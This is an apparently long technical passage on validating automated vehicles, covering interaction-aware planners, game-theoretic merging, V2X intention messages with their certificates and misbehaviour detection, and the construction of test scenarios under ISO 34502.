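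Trautman also reports that multi-goal IGP performed comparably with human remote drivers at densities near one person per square metre, but this refers to how quickly the robot crossed the floor on the runs it completed. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, all five multi-goal IGP runs were unsafe, whereas the human drivers never needed an emergency stop. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the operator's presence near the robot probably influenced the crowd. The operator had also designed the method and judged which runs were unsafe, so a repeat with an independent judge would be more convincing.

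At 0.3 m/s, the robot could correct a wrong guess about someone's cooperation by stopping almost instantly. A car at 50 km/h can't.

### Planning on the other driver's best response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, model the human driver as someone who chooses the best response to what the car does. To find out what counts as best, they use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from people's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the behaviour comes from people in a driving simulator. The planner then solves one problem inside another:

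1. For each plan u that the car could follow, find the driver's best response h(u).
2. Choose the u that gives the car the highest reward when the driver does h(u).

Without being programmed to do so, the car then merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to make them move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. A user study suggested that people responded as planned. Unlike blocking two lanes, backing up is courteous, but the car did both simply to get a higher reward.

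This is close to the conditional design that Trautman rejected. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues make a similar objection in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They point out that this approach treats the human as a pure follower, who knows the car's plan in advance and accommodates it completely. Real drivers can't see the plan, and they also try to influence the car.

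Their alternative divides planning between two time scales. The strategic part covers the next 5 seconds in half-second steps, using simplified physics. It treats the encounter as a game in which both sides keep choosing as the situation changes. It works backwards from the last step. For every arrangement of the two vehicles, it calculates the driver's likely response to each action by the car, then the car's best action. This produces a table of how good each arrangement is for the car. The tactical part plans the next half-second with more accurate physics and uses the table to rate the arrangement that would result.

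The model driver doesn't always choose the best action. The probability of each action a is proportional to:

exp(β × Q(a))

Q(a) is how good action a is for the driver, and β expresses confidence in the model. If yielding is worth 2 points more to the driver than going, the model driver yields 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 65% when β is 0.3. In one of Fisac and colleagues' overtaking tests, the car overtook when β was 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3.

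In simulation, the full planner completed a difficult merge and an overtaking manoeuvre that the tactical part alone did not. But success meant getting in front of the human-driven car, and the reward favoured being ahead. In one run, the automated car reached 144 km/h, about 18 km/h above its target speed. In another, it first drove up close behind the human driver to press them to change lanes. A planner's aggressiveness depends, as Fisac and colleagues say, on the reward its designers choose, so a validator has to examine the reward as well as the method.

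### A merging game

Suppose an automated vehicle and another car are heading for the same gap, and each can go or yield. The vehicle's designers might score the outcomes like this:

| | Other driver yields | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle goes | 2 | −100 |
| Vehicle yields | −1 | 0 |

If the other driver yields with probability p, going is worth 2p − 100(1 − p) on average and yielding is worth −p. Going is better only if p exceeds 100/103, or about 97%. At 90%, going averages −8.2 and yielding −0.9.

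In the earlier motorway example, a joint predictor gave a 92% chance that the other car would slow if the vehicle merged. Under these payoffs the vehicle should wait, because that chance is below the 97% threshold for merging. The payoffs are lenient, because they make a crash only 50 times as bad as a successful merge is good. With a crash at −10,000, the threshold would rise to 99.97%. Engineers could show with 95% confidence that drivers meet the 97% threshold by observing about 100 similar encounters in which every driver yielded. For 99.97%, they would need about 10,000 such encounters.

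A vehicle usually doesn't have to commit itself on such odds, because it can begin to merge and back out if the other car keeps coming. If it couldn't, it would make little progress in heavy traffic. Contingency planners, such as the one Bouzidi and colleagues tested in 2025, prepare for having to back out. The game describes the last moment when the vehicle can still do so. It also assumes that both sides want to avoid a crash, which may not be true of an armed opponent.

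### Estimating whether the other driver will yield

Wilko Schwarting and colleagues (2019) estimate how selfish each driver is, using a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. They were responding to a problem that MIT News describes: self-driving cars assume that all people act the same way, which makes them too cautious. The measure is an angle φ, and the driver is assumed to maximise:

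cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × the other side's payoff

At 0° a driver cares only about their own payoff, and at 45° they care equally about both. Suppose the other driver in the merging game has the same payoffs as the vehicle, so whoever goes first gets 2 and whoever yields gets 0. For a driver at 30°, going first is worth 1.73 and yielding is worth 1.00, so this driver still prefers to go first. A driver prefers to yield only above 45°. The vehicle estimates the angle from the driver's movements. But the angle measures willingness to yield, not attention, so a generous driver who is looking at a phone may not yield.

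Level-k reasoning instead assumes that people think a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 driver follows a simple habit, such as holding speed, without considering anyone else. A level-1 driver responds to others as if they were all level 0, a level-2 driver as if they were all level 1, and so on. In the merging game, level-0 drivers go, level-1 drivers yield and level-2 drivers go. If the vehicle mistakes a level-2 driver for level 1, both go and crash. These choices also depend on the habit engineers give to level 0. If that habit is to slow down near a merge, every level's choice reverses.

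A vehicle can also allow for several types of driver and update the probability of each as it watches. Suppose 60% of drivers in this position are willing to yield. Willing drivers ease off within a second 80% of the time, and unwilling ones 10% of the time. If this driver eases off, the probability that they are willing rises to 92%, which is still too low for the vehicle to go. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 99%, so the vehicle should wait for that sign if it has room.

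Planners that take account of the value of waiting usually treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the situation, here the driver's type, is hidden. Such a planner may also have the vehicle edge towards the lane to see whether the driver slows. Engineers have to avoid treating two readings of the same deceleration as independent evidence, because this makes the planner's estimate of the driver's type more certain than it should be.

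### When the model of the other driver is wrong

All these methods can fail if people don't behave as the model assumes. Fisac and colleagues tested an extended version of the tactical planner against a driver who held 24 m/s. This version assumed that the driver knew the car's plan, and at every step it predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second. The car eventually braked abruptly and stayed behind. In another test, they extended their own two-level planner to calculate how the car's movements would influence the driver. The car moved into the driver's lane before it had finished passing, and the two collided.

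A validator should therefore test the planner against simulated drivers who don't fit its model, such as those who hold their speed, respond late, or accelerate to close the gap. The manufacturer should also vary the planner's confidence in the model, as Fisac and colleagues varied β, and report when the vehicle's choice changes. If a small change in confidence makes the vehicle merge instead of wait, the safety case needs good evidence for the value used.

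Simulated people can also make way more readily than real people do. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, found that a version of IGP which had no collisions in a crowd simulator was unsafe in 17% of runs among recorded pedestrians. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, which had no collisions in its designers' simulations, had the same rate. Trautman and Patel counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within 21 centimetres of someone, the closest any two people came to each other in the recording.

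For each run, Trautman and Patel removed one pedestrian from the recording and gave the planner that person's start and destination. The others had already made room for the missing person, so at least one path through the crowd existed. But recorded people can't make room for a robot that takes a different path, so this test can be too harsh, whereas the simulator is too lenient. Trautman and Patel conclude that either kind of test can show that a planner is unlikely to work, but neither can show that it will work.

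Using both tests would still be informative. If a planner does well among cooperative simulated people but badly among recorded ones, its safety probably depends heavily on others giving way.

Experiments can help determine how much people react to the vehicle. *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* put 19 drivers in a simulator and recorded whether they chose to turn left in front of an oncoming automated car and how long they took to decide. A manufacturer could run the same kind of experiment with its own planner and compare people's choices with the planner's predictions. Nineteen drivers are enough to show that a model is badly wrong, but not to establish a 97% probability of yielding.

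*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) models merging from the drivers' control inputs up to their decisions. Simulated drivers based on such a model would test a planner better than ones that share its assumptions, because those tend to favour the planner.

### When more than one outcome makes sense

If the automated vehicle and the other driver have the same payoffs, the merging game has two equilibria, which are outcomes where neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the vehicle goes and the driver yields, or the reverse. The calculation doesn't determine which one will happen, so the planner may act on the first while the driver acts on the second, and both go.

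In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random, yielding with a probability of 100/103. Both yield in 94% of encounters, which is another form of freezing, and they crash in about one in 1,200. Traffic rules and customs usually prevent this by making it clear who goes first. The risk is greatest where priority is unclear, such as when two cars are level as their lanes merge.

A validator can test for mismatches between the planner and the other driver by setting up merges in which neither has an obvious claim to go first, and changing the other car's arrival by a tenth of a second at a time. The simulated driver should sometimes follow the equilibrium that the planner didn't choose. If the planner searches for its answer from an initial guess, the validator should also vary that guess in the same scene. The results should show how often both cars go and how often both wait, because an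 average score can hide a few crashes among many smooth merges.

### When the calculation takes too long

If each person in a crowd can move in eight directions at each step, five people have 8⁵⁰ (more than 10⁴⁵) possible sets of paths over ten steps, so planners have to simplify. In Trautman's experiment, IGP accounted for only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Fisac and colleagues considered only one other driver, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Their simpler strategic table has about 74,000 entries. Adding a second driver's position and speed at the same resolution would increase that to about 320 million.

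They calculated their table in advance, which makes it quick to use on the road, but engineers need a table for each kind of situation the vehicle may meet. Other methods calculate during the drive. In Trautman and Patel's shorter test runs, a version of IGP that sampled 100,000 possible sets of paths took 2.3 seconds on average to produce each plan, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 32 metres. Their faster method took 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels about 3 metres.

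The validator should measure the longest planning time as well as the average, on the vehicle's own computer, in the most crowded scenes in the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). It should also test what the planner leaves out. If the planner considers five people, the test should include a sixth who seems unimportant at first and then turns into the vehicle's path.

### When the vehicle pushes people who do not give way

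A planner that counts on other people's reactions can make progress by leaving them to avoid the crash. Suppose a vehicle merges 10 metres ahead of a car that is travelling 5 m/s faster. The braking that the other driver needs depends on how quickly they react:

| The other driver's reaction time | Braking needed to avoid a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 m/s² |
| 1 second | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 seconds | 5.0 m/s² |
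| 2 seconds | Too late to avoid a collision |

The planner will treat this merge as a minor inconvenience if the model driver reacts at once, but if the real driver takes a second and a half to react, they have to brake hard. No collision occurs in either case, so a test that counts only collisions would miss the difference.

A validator can run each merge several times, slowing the other driver's reactions each time, and record how hard that driver has to brake and how close the cars come. It should compare these figures with those from human drivers merging in the same scene, since people also rely on each other to make room. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes evaluating interaction-aware planners with a framework that takes account of the people who encounter them. This is useful because a driver may feel threatened by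 a merge even if the distances look acceptable.

Designers can make the vehicle less aggressive by adding a penalty to its reward whenever another driver has to brake hard or swerve. But they can't make it wait for everyone, partly because approval rules forbid it from disrupting traffic. The penalty should be larger when the other person is a pedestrian or cyclist, who would be hurt more badly in a collision. Some duties should not be traded off at all, such as stopping for a school bus, which Waymo's vehicles sometimes failed to do before a recall.

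## Receiving other vehicles' intentions by radio and detecting false messages

In the side-road example, the automated vehicle had to guess from a waiting car's movements whether that car would pull out. A radio message from the car stating its intention would reduce the guesswork. Engineers call such links V2X, for "vehicle-to-everything", because they connect vehicles with each other, with roadside equipment and with devices that pedestrians carry. The messages can also come from vehicles around corners, which cameras and lidar can't detect. But a message can be wrong because the sender's equipment is faulty, the sender's plans change or someone wants to mislead the receiver.

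### From position reports to negotiated manoeuvres

SAE International writes the V2X message standards for North America, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) writes them for Europe. The main types, from the simplest to the most ambitious, are:

| Type | North America | Europe | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Basic Safety Message (BSM) | Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) | The sender's position, speed and heading |
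| Shared perception | Sensor Data Sharing Message | Collective Perception Message | Objects that the sender's sensors have detected |
| Manoeuvre coordination | Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Message | Maneuver Coordination Message (in preparation) | What the sender plans to do, or wants others to do |

A vehicle broadcasts status messages up to ten times a second. These can show a receiver, for example, that a car is behind a hedge and how fast it is moving, but the receiver still has to predict whether the car will pull out. ETSI defines a separate message for hazards such as emergency braking.

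Vehicles can also share what their sensors detect, which covers people who have no radio. 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecommunications companies, describes a public demonstration of this in *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*. Two cars shared sensor data, which triggered a warning about a pedestrian crossing at a junction with a blocked view.

The North American standard for manoeuvre coordination is SAE's *J3186_202303 Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023). In *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022), Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues explain how the negotiation works. One vehicle sends a request that sets out what each participant should do, and each participant agrees or refuses. A single refusal ends the negotiation. If everyone agrees, the manoeuvre starts, but any participant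 can still cancel it, for example because of a flat tyre. Ambulances and police cars don't have to negotiate.

*Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) describes ETSI's less formal approach, in which vehicles would share both the trajectory they plan to follow and the one they would prefer, so that others can make room. ETSI has also added an optional field to the newer version of its status message, in which vehicles would give their future trajectory about once a second. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 14 metres between these updates.

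### How much a stated intention helps

*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) simulated lane changes on a six-lane motorway. A vehicle planning to change lanes could request that a car in the next lane brake gently for one second. Before sending the request, it had to predict whether the lane change would work. In the baseline, the prediction assumed that the nearest vehicles would keep their current speed. With intention sharing, it used the planned trajectories of vehicles up to 500 metres ahead.

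| Vehicles per km of lane | Success rate, constant-speed prediction | Success rate, shared intentions | Failed attempts per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 57% | 85% | 3.1 → 0.7 |
| 25 | 41% | 79% | 5.2 → 1.6 |

These gains are probably larger than a real vehicle would get. Constant speed is about the simplest prediction to compare against, and the shared trajectories were almost perfect because they came from the simulator's own model of how vehicles move. Real messages also get lost, so Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) sent intention messages between real vehicles on highways and measured how many arrived.

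Even with nearly perfect information and no dishonest senders, 21% of attempts failed in the denser traffic. Most failed because vehicles more than 500 metres ahead changed lanes or slowed down, which changed what everyone behind them did. A stated intention is the sender's current plan, which depends on what other road users do. An automated vehicle may revise its plan several times a second, and a human driver who has signalled that they will wait may get impatient. The receiver should therefore use the message to adjust its prediction, not replace it. If it gave the waiting car a 95% chance of staying put, a confirming message might raise that to 99%, but not to 100%.

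### Who has the radios

There are two competing radio technologies. Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) is a relative of Wi-Fi, while cellular V2X (C-V2X) adapts mobile-phone technology so that vehicles can exchange messages directly. A radio built for one can't receive messages sent with the other.

The United States has chosen C-V2X. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the technical rules in its *Second Report and Order*. Since February 2025, the FCC has offered new licences only for C-V2X, and DSRC must shut down on 14 December 2026. According to ITS International's *C-V2X final countdown*, users get three 10 MHz channels, which they can combine.

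American deployment is still mostly local. The US Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes demonstrations in Texas and Utah in the summer of 2026, in which roadside equipment warned drivers who were about to run a red light and gave emergency vehicles priority at signals. Carmakers' own vehicles took part, so the system no longer depends entirely on radios fitted after purchase. 5GAA's *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First "Day One Deployment District"*, about a 2025 installation in Georgia, cites an estimate that equipping the whole country would cost $6.5 billion.

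The European Union reserved spectrum near 5.9 GHz for road safety in 2020 but did not choose a technology, so equipped cars from different makers may be unable to communicate. 5GAA expects mass-market cars to start using the newer, 5G form of C-V2X between 2026 and 2029, although its members have an interest in that forecast. China chose C-V2X and assigned it 20 MHz in 2018. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* reported that radio warnings to drivers were spreading there as part of government strategy, but cooperative manoeuvres were further off.

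For many years, most of the cars an automated vehicle meets will send no messages. If one car in ten has a compatible radio, the vehicle will receive messages from only one in ten of the cars waiting in side roads. It can't treat the absence of a message as evidence that a side road is empty.

### Certificates, pseudonyms and revocation

Anyone with a suitable transmitter could broadcast false positions, so vehicles sign their messages using a method from the IEEE 1609.2 standard. An authority gives the vehicle a certificate containing a public key. The vehicle keeps a matching private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature for each message. The receiver uses the public key to check the signature, and checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate. If someone has altered the message, or the sender has no valid certificate, one of these checks fails and the receiver discards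 the message.

A permanent certificate would let anyone with a few roadside receivers track a car around a city. The authority therefore issues each vehicle a batch of certificates that don't name it, and the vehicle switches between these pseudonyms. This protects privacy but makes dishonest senders harder to catch. Receivers lose track of a sender's history each time its pseudonym changes, and a vehicle with several valid certificates can pose as several vehicles at once (a Sybil attack).

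If a sender turns out to be faulty or dishonest, the authority can revoke its certificates by distributing a list of those that receivers should ignore, but this works only if receivers have an up-to-date list. The authority can instead refuse to issue new certificates and let the old ones expire. That needs no list, but a vehicle holding a week's supply of certificates could keep sending false messages for a week.

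A valid signature shows that the sender is authorised to send messages, but not that their content is true. Monteuuis and colleagues call false content with a valid signature "authenticated-but-wrong" data. The sender may be an attacker, or a car whose broken satellite receiver gives it wrong positions, which it then signs and sends.

### Checking whether the content is true

Checking signed messages for false content is called misbehaviour detection. It usually begins by examining a single message on its own. The receiver can reject a speed of 200 km/h in a residential street, a position in a lane that isn't on the map, or a position beyond radio range. Honest senders sometimes fail these tests. Monteuuis and colleagues point out that an ambulance may have good reason to drive far above the speed limit.

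The receiver then compares successive messages. A car that reports a speed of 14 m/s should move about 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds. If its reported position moves 5 metres in that time, the position and speed can't both be right, but the sender may still be honest. Ordinary satellite positioning errors would explain the 3.6-metre difference if the first position was 1.8 metres too far back and the second 1.8 metres too far forward. The receiving vehicle can stop relying on the position at once, but it should wait for more messages before treating the sender as an attacker.

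Slower updates can instead cause honest messages to be flagged as false. In *VeReMi*, Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) tested a check that compares a car's reported speed with the speed implied by its last two positions, taken one second apart. Honest drivers sometimes failed the check when they braked for traffic lights. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 14 m/s covers 10 metres in the next second, which implies a speed of 10 m/s, but it correctly reports 6 m/s at the end of that second. The study's strictest setting would flag this message as false, because the difference of 4 m/s exceeds the 2.5 m/s it allowed.

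Next, the receiver can compare the message with data from its own sensors. If a message places a car 20 metres ahead but the camera and radar show an empty road, the receiver has good reason to ignore the message. This is probably the most useful check, because an attacker who controls a radio usually doesn't control the receiver's camera. However, the check doesn't work for a car hidden behind a building, where a message would help most.

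To check a report of a car it cannot see, the receiver has to compare messages from different senders. If three vehicles with a clear view report an empty junction and a fourth reports a car there, the fourth is probably wrong. But a dishonest sender with several pseudonyms can make its false reports appear to come from several vehicles. *CATS* (2025) describes a system for rating how far to trust each sender, which its developers tested in simulations of Berlin and Boston. Some of the simulated attackers alternated between good and bad data to avoid detection. The developers accept a trade-off between letting bad messages through and discarding good ones.

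Finally, the vehicle can send a report, with the suspicious messages, to an authority that investigates and may revoke the sender's certificates. This process protects other road users later but takes far too long to help a vehicle three seconds from a junction. In 2022, the draft ETSI standard for detection and reporting covered status and hazard messages but not manoeuvre coordination. Monteuuis and colleagues found 16 possible attacks on the SAE protocol and rated eight high-risk. In one, an attacker causes two vehicles to accept manoeuvres that take them to the same place at the same time. Each request looks reasonable by itself, so the receivers would need to compare them to detect the attack.

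### Why a consistent lie is harder to catch

An attacker who invents a new position for every message is easy to catch because the positions are inconsistent with each other. Adding the same error to every true position is much harder to detect, because the false positions then change exactly as the real car's do.

Van der Heijden and colleagues tested this with an error of about 290 metres. In dense traffic where 30% of vehicles were attackers, only about 30% of the messages that the speed check flagged were false, so it did no better than choosing messages at random. The range check caught some of the false messages, depending on where the receiver was. If the error had been only 3 metres, enough to put the car in the wrong lane, the range check would hardly ever have caught it either. To detect it, the receiver would have needed its own sensors or reports from other vehicles that could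 see the car.

### Too many false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can raise too many false alarms in busy traffic. If 100 nearby vehicles each send ten messages a second, the receiver must check 1,000 messages a second. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest messages will raise about one false alarm a second, or 3,600 an hour. Braking for each one would make the vehicle unusable, and reporting each one would send the authority a great many useless reports.

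How far engineers can trust an alarm also depends on how common attackers are. Suppose the detector catches 90% of false messages:

| Share of messages that are false | True alarms per second | False alarms per second | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 0.7 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 8% |

Both rows describe the same detector. Researchers usually test with a large share of attackers to get enough cases to study, which can make a detector look much more trustworthy than it would be on the road.

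A detector can be set to raise an alarm only after several suspicious messages from the same sender. If errors were independent, requiring three in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion, but they are not independent, because a car in a street of tall buildings may report bad positions for a minute and fail the check repeatedly. Waiting for more messages also leaves less time to respond to a real attack.

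### Results on the VeReMi datasets

Many researchers test their detectors on VeReMi, a series of simulated datasets that label each message as true or false. Van der Heijden and colleagues built the first from 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each 100 seconds long, and included five kinds of false position. The range check and the speed check caught different attacks, and the researchers recommended combining them. A third check, which treats an unknown vehicle as suspicious if it first appears close by, did very badly against every attack except the one in which a moving car starts reporting that it has stopped.

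In 2020, VeReMi Extension added realistic sensor errors and more kinds of attack, with 30% of vehicles as attackers. The 2026 version, VeReMi NextGen, simulates the German city of Ingolstadt. It has 15 kinds of attack, cautious and aggressive drivers, and 20% attackers. It also uses separate areas of the city for training and testing, so a detector can't score well by memorising streets. Its developers found that attacks were harder to detect than in the 2020 version, which suggests some earlier scores were too optimistic.

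*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) tested a learned detector on the VeReMi dataset with some of the data missing. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of false messages caught, and a perfect score is 1. With 20% of the data missing at random, the detector scored 0.88 against senders that always reported the same position and 0.86 against senders that reported random positions. It did better than a widely used method based on decision trees, but it still misclassified 18% of the samples in the same-position test. Both kinds of attack are crude, and the detector was highly vulnerable to attackers who hid false data in the natural gaps.

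The VeReMi datasets can't show whether a false message would cause a crash, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to it. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a closed-loop simulation with 1,870 vehicles over one hour. A fifth of the vehicles were attackers, and 150 of the others changed speed in response to messages. There were 66 collisions without an attack and 105 when attackers sent false reports of speed and movement. With other kinds of attack, the total ranged from 60 to 76, close enough to 66 that chance could explain the difference.

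In one simulated crash, a stationary car reported that it was travelling at 46 m/s, and the car behind accelerated and hit it at about 24 km/h. The following car's radar, or a comparison of the stationary car's successive reported positions, should have revealed the error, but the cars acted on messages without misbehaviour detection. Gaber and colleagues also switched off the simulator's safe-speed check while the cars were acting on messages, which may partly explain why there were many collisions even without an attack. The study is useful as a worst case, but it covers only one traffic scenario with one set of random choices.

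It also shows how false information can spread through accurate messages. In another run, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and a second car responded by moving off. The second car accurately reported its own movement, and a third car accelerated in response. Checking the second car's message would have found nothing wrong, because the message was true.

### False data in shared perception

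Shared perception gives an attacker more opportunities, because a sender can invent or omit other road users as well as misreport its own position. The receiver can't dismiss every object it doesn't detect itself, since the messages are meant to reveal such objects.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested attacks in which a participant sends false sensor data to make other vehicles brake hard or to increase their risk of a collision. More than 86% of the attacks succeeded in simulation. Having honest vehicles compare their observations detected 91.5% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 3%. That is a good result for a first defence, but a vehicle that ran this check ten times a second at the same false-positive rate would get a false alarm about every three seconds.

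Attackers can also adapt to such a defence. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents an attack that shifts the apparent positions of objects slightly while evading anomaly detection, and times these shifts to cause unsafe driving. The paper also proposes a defence that examines individual objects and detects such small changes better. It recommends testing the whole system, from the false data to the vehicle's movement, which seems right because a small error matters only if it changes how the vehicle drives.

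Data for comparing defences is only starting to appear. *Synthetic Collective Perception Message Dataset Derived from BurST-ADMA* (Yüce, 2026) provides simulated messages for this purpose, and the accompanying paper describes the dataset as the first of its kind.

### How much safety credit messages deserve

A validator can decide how far to trust a message by considering what would happen if it were false, late or missing. If a message makes the vehicle drive more cautiously, the risk is usually small. Suppose an unconfirmed message reports a car about to emerge from a hidden side road, and the vehicle slows from 50 to 40 km/h. If the message is true, the vehicle can stop in about 13 metres instead of 19. If it is false, the passengers lose about a second. But the vehicle should normally have some confirmation from its own sensors before braking hard, because the driver behind may not react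 in time.

The vehicle should rely much less on messages that make it less careful. In the earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) example, a vehicle following another at 72 km/h needed a gap of 43 metres. If the lead car sent a message whenever it braked, the follower's response time might fall from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds, and the required gap would shrink to about 29 metres. But if the message got lost at that shorter gap, the follower would have to brake at about 5.4 m/s² instead of 4 to avoid a collision. It could do that on a dry road but perhaps not on a wet or icy one. The manufacturer should therefore keep the 43-metre gap unless it can show that the vehicle is still safe when the message doesn't arrive. The vehicle also shouldn't pass a waiting car faster because it has received a message that the car will stay put.

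The manufacturer should first show that the vehicle meets its safety target with the radio switched off. It can then claim a further reduction in risk for true messages, in proportion to how many other vehicles send them. If 10% of cars have compatible radios and their messages would prevent 80% of a certain kind of collision with those cars, the total number of such collisions falls by only 8%.

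The validator should then ask for closed-loop tests with false, delayed and missing messages, including false positions that are consistent over time. These tests should count near-collisions as well as collisions. When attackers in Gaber and colleagues' study reported false vehicle dimensions, collisions stayed at 66, but the number of times two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 861.

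## Building test scenarios and simulated road users

Closed-loop tests put the vehicle in scenarios with simulated road users who react to it. If engineers choose easy scenarios or make the road users unusually cooperative, a poor vehicle can pass.

### From a description to a single run

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail, and engineers still use these levels. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each, so that a computer or a test driver can run it.

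| Level | Example: a car cuts in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car moves into the lane just ahead of the test vehicle |
| Logical | Test vehicle at 60–130 km/h; other car 0–60 km/h slower; gap of 5–60 m; sideways speed of 0.5–2 m/s; road dry to wet |
| Concrete | Test vehicle at 72 km/h; other car 29 km/h slower; gap of 20 m; sideways speed of 1 m/s; dry road |

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) describes another level, the abstract scenario, between functional and logical scenarios. An abstract scenario specifies conditions that must hold, for example that the other car ends up ahead with less than three seconds to a collision, but not the movements that lead to them. This is most useful in cities, where listing parameter ranges for every road user in advance is awkward.

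Testing every combination of ten values for each of the five quantities in the table takes 100,000 runs. At ten minutes a run, this would take almost two years on a test track operating day and night, and adding a sixth quantity would extend it to nineteen years. Engineers therefore do most runs in simulation and concentrate on values near the limit of what the vehicle can handle.

The European Commission's regulation, in its original 2022 text, gives such a limit for cut-ins. The vehicle must avoid the collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters its lane, is more than:

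v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the vehicle's maximum deceleration (usually 6 m/s²), ρ is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. In the concrete scenario, v is 8 m/s, so the limit is 0.92 seconds, or a gap of about 7 metres. Runs with gaps of 6 to 9 metres are therefore more informative about emergency braking than runs with gaps of 50 metres. The regulation requires tests on both sides of the limit.

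### The steps in ISO 34502

The main international standard for this work is ISO 34502. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) sets out these steps:

1. State what the tests must show, such as a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour.
2. Define the range of situations that matter.
3. Find the risk factors in them and build critical scenarios, which contain at least one.
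4. Choose test scenarios that cover the range.
5. Fix the concrete values and assign each run to a simulator, a track or another test platform.
6. Run the tests.
7. Combine the results into an overall judgement.

A risk factor is anything that makes harm more likely or more severe. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* explains that the standard sorts risk factors by whether they affect perception, planning or control. Low sun affects perception, for example, and ice affects control. Planning risks come from other traffic. On highways they include cars that cut in, pull out of the lane and reveal a slow vehicle ahead, approach too fast from behind, or drive too slowly in front. The standard assumes that drivers behave reasonably, so it leaves out reversing and U-turns.

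Because this analysis hardly depends on how a particular vehicle works, a regulator can use the same scenarios for different manufacturers. But the analysis misses weaknesses in particular software, such as a network that misclassifies trailers, which engineers have to find by analysing the system. ISO 34502 covers only limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. Its dangerous cut-ins would still be useful for testing against a hostile driver, but the standard has no method for predicting which one such a driver would choose.

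A companion standard, ISO 34505, covers how to turn scenarios into tests. According to a retailer's summary, iTeh's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, engineers rate scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity, and every test case must include its purpose, inputs, steps and expected result.

### Where scenarios come from

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
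|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | Shows what people do and how often | Contains few near-collisions |
| Crash records | Show which situations injure people | Include only crashes that have already happened |
| Expert lists | Can include events nobody has recorded | Miss unexpected combinations; give no frequencies |
| Generated cases | Provide many dangerous variants cheaply | May be unrealistic; give no frequencies |

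The Commission accepts scenarios from data and expert knowledge, but manufacturers must support their parameter values with evidence. It adds that the values for critical scenarios shouldn't be limited to those already observed. For example, a test set limited to what the Aachen campus video recorded would contain no emergency stops.

Theocharous and colleagues generated their artificial near-collisions from 53 ordinary recordings. Their software picked a point on the vehicle's future path and searched for a drivable route that would bring another car there at the same moment. It succeeded in 979 of 1,060 attempts. After rendering and quality checks, the finished set had 188 scenarios. However, the moving cars travelled at only 15–30 km/h and none approached from behind, so even a large set made this way would cover a narrow range of dangers. Engineers can also search for failures automatically,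 using software that keeps adjusting other road users' movements until the vehicle crashes.

Regulators are starting to organise the exchange of scenarios between countries. GlobalAutoRegs lists the first meeting of a UN task force on this for 17 December 2026.

### What the scenarios leave out

A manufacturer can argue that its test set is complete enough by reporting how much of each parameter range it has tested and whether everything in the operational design domain (ODD) appears in at least one test. The Commission's list of things to consider extends to animals and shopping carts. But these two measures don't cover situations that nobody thought of. ISO recommends looking for those by varying known hazardous scenarios and by testing randomly within set constraints.

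Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate to work out how likely the next encounter is to be of a new kind. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. If engineers sort 100,000 recorded encounters into kinds and find 40 kinds that occur only once, the chance is about one in 2,500. A fleet with 380,000 encounters a day would then have about 150 encounters of new kinds daily, most of them harmless. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the encounters, and it doesn't apply to a city where they haven't recorded any.

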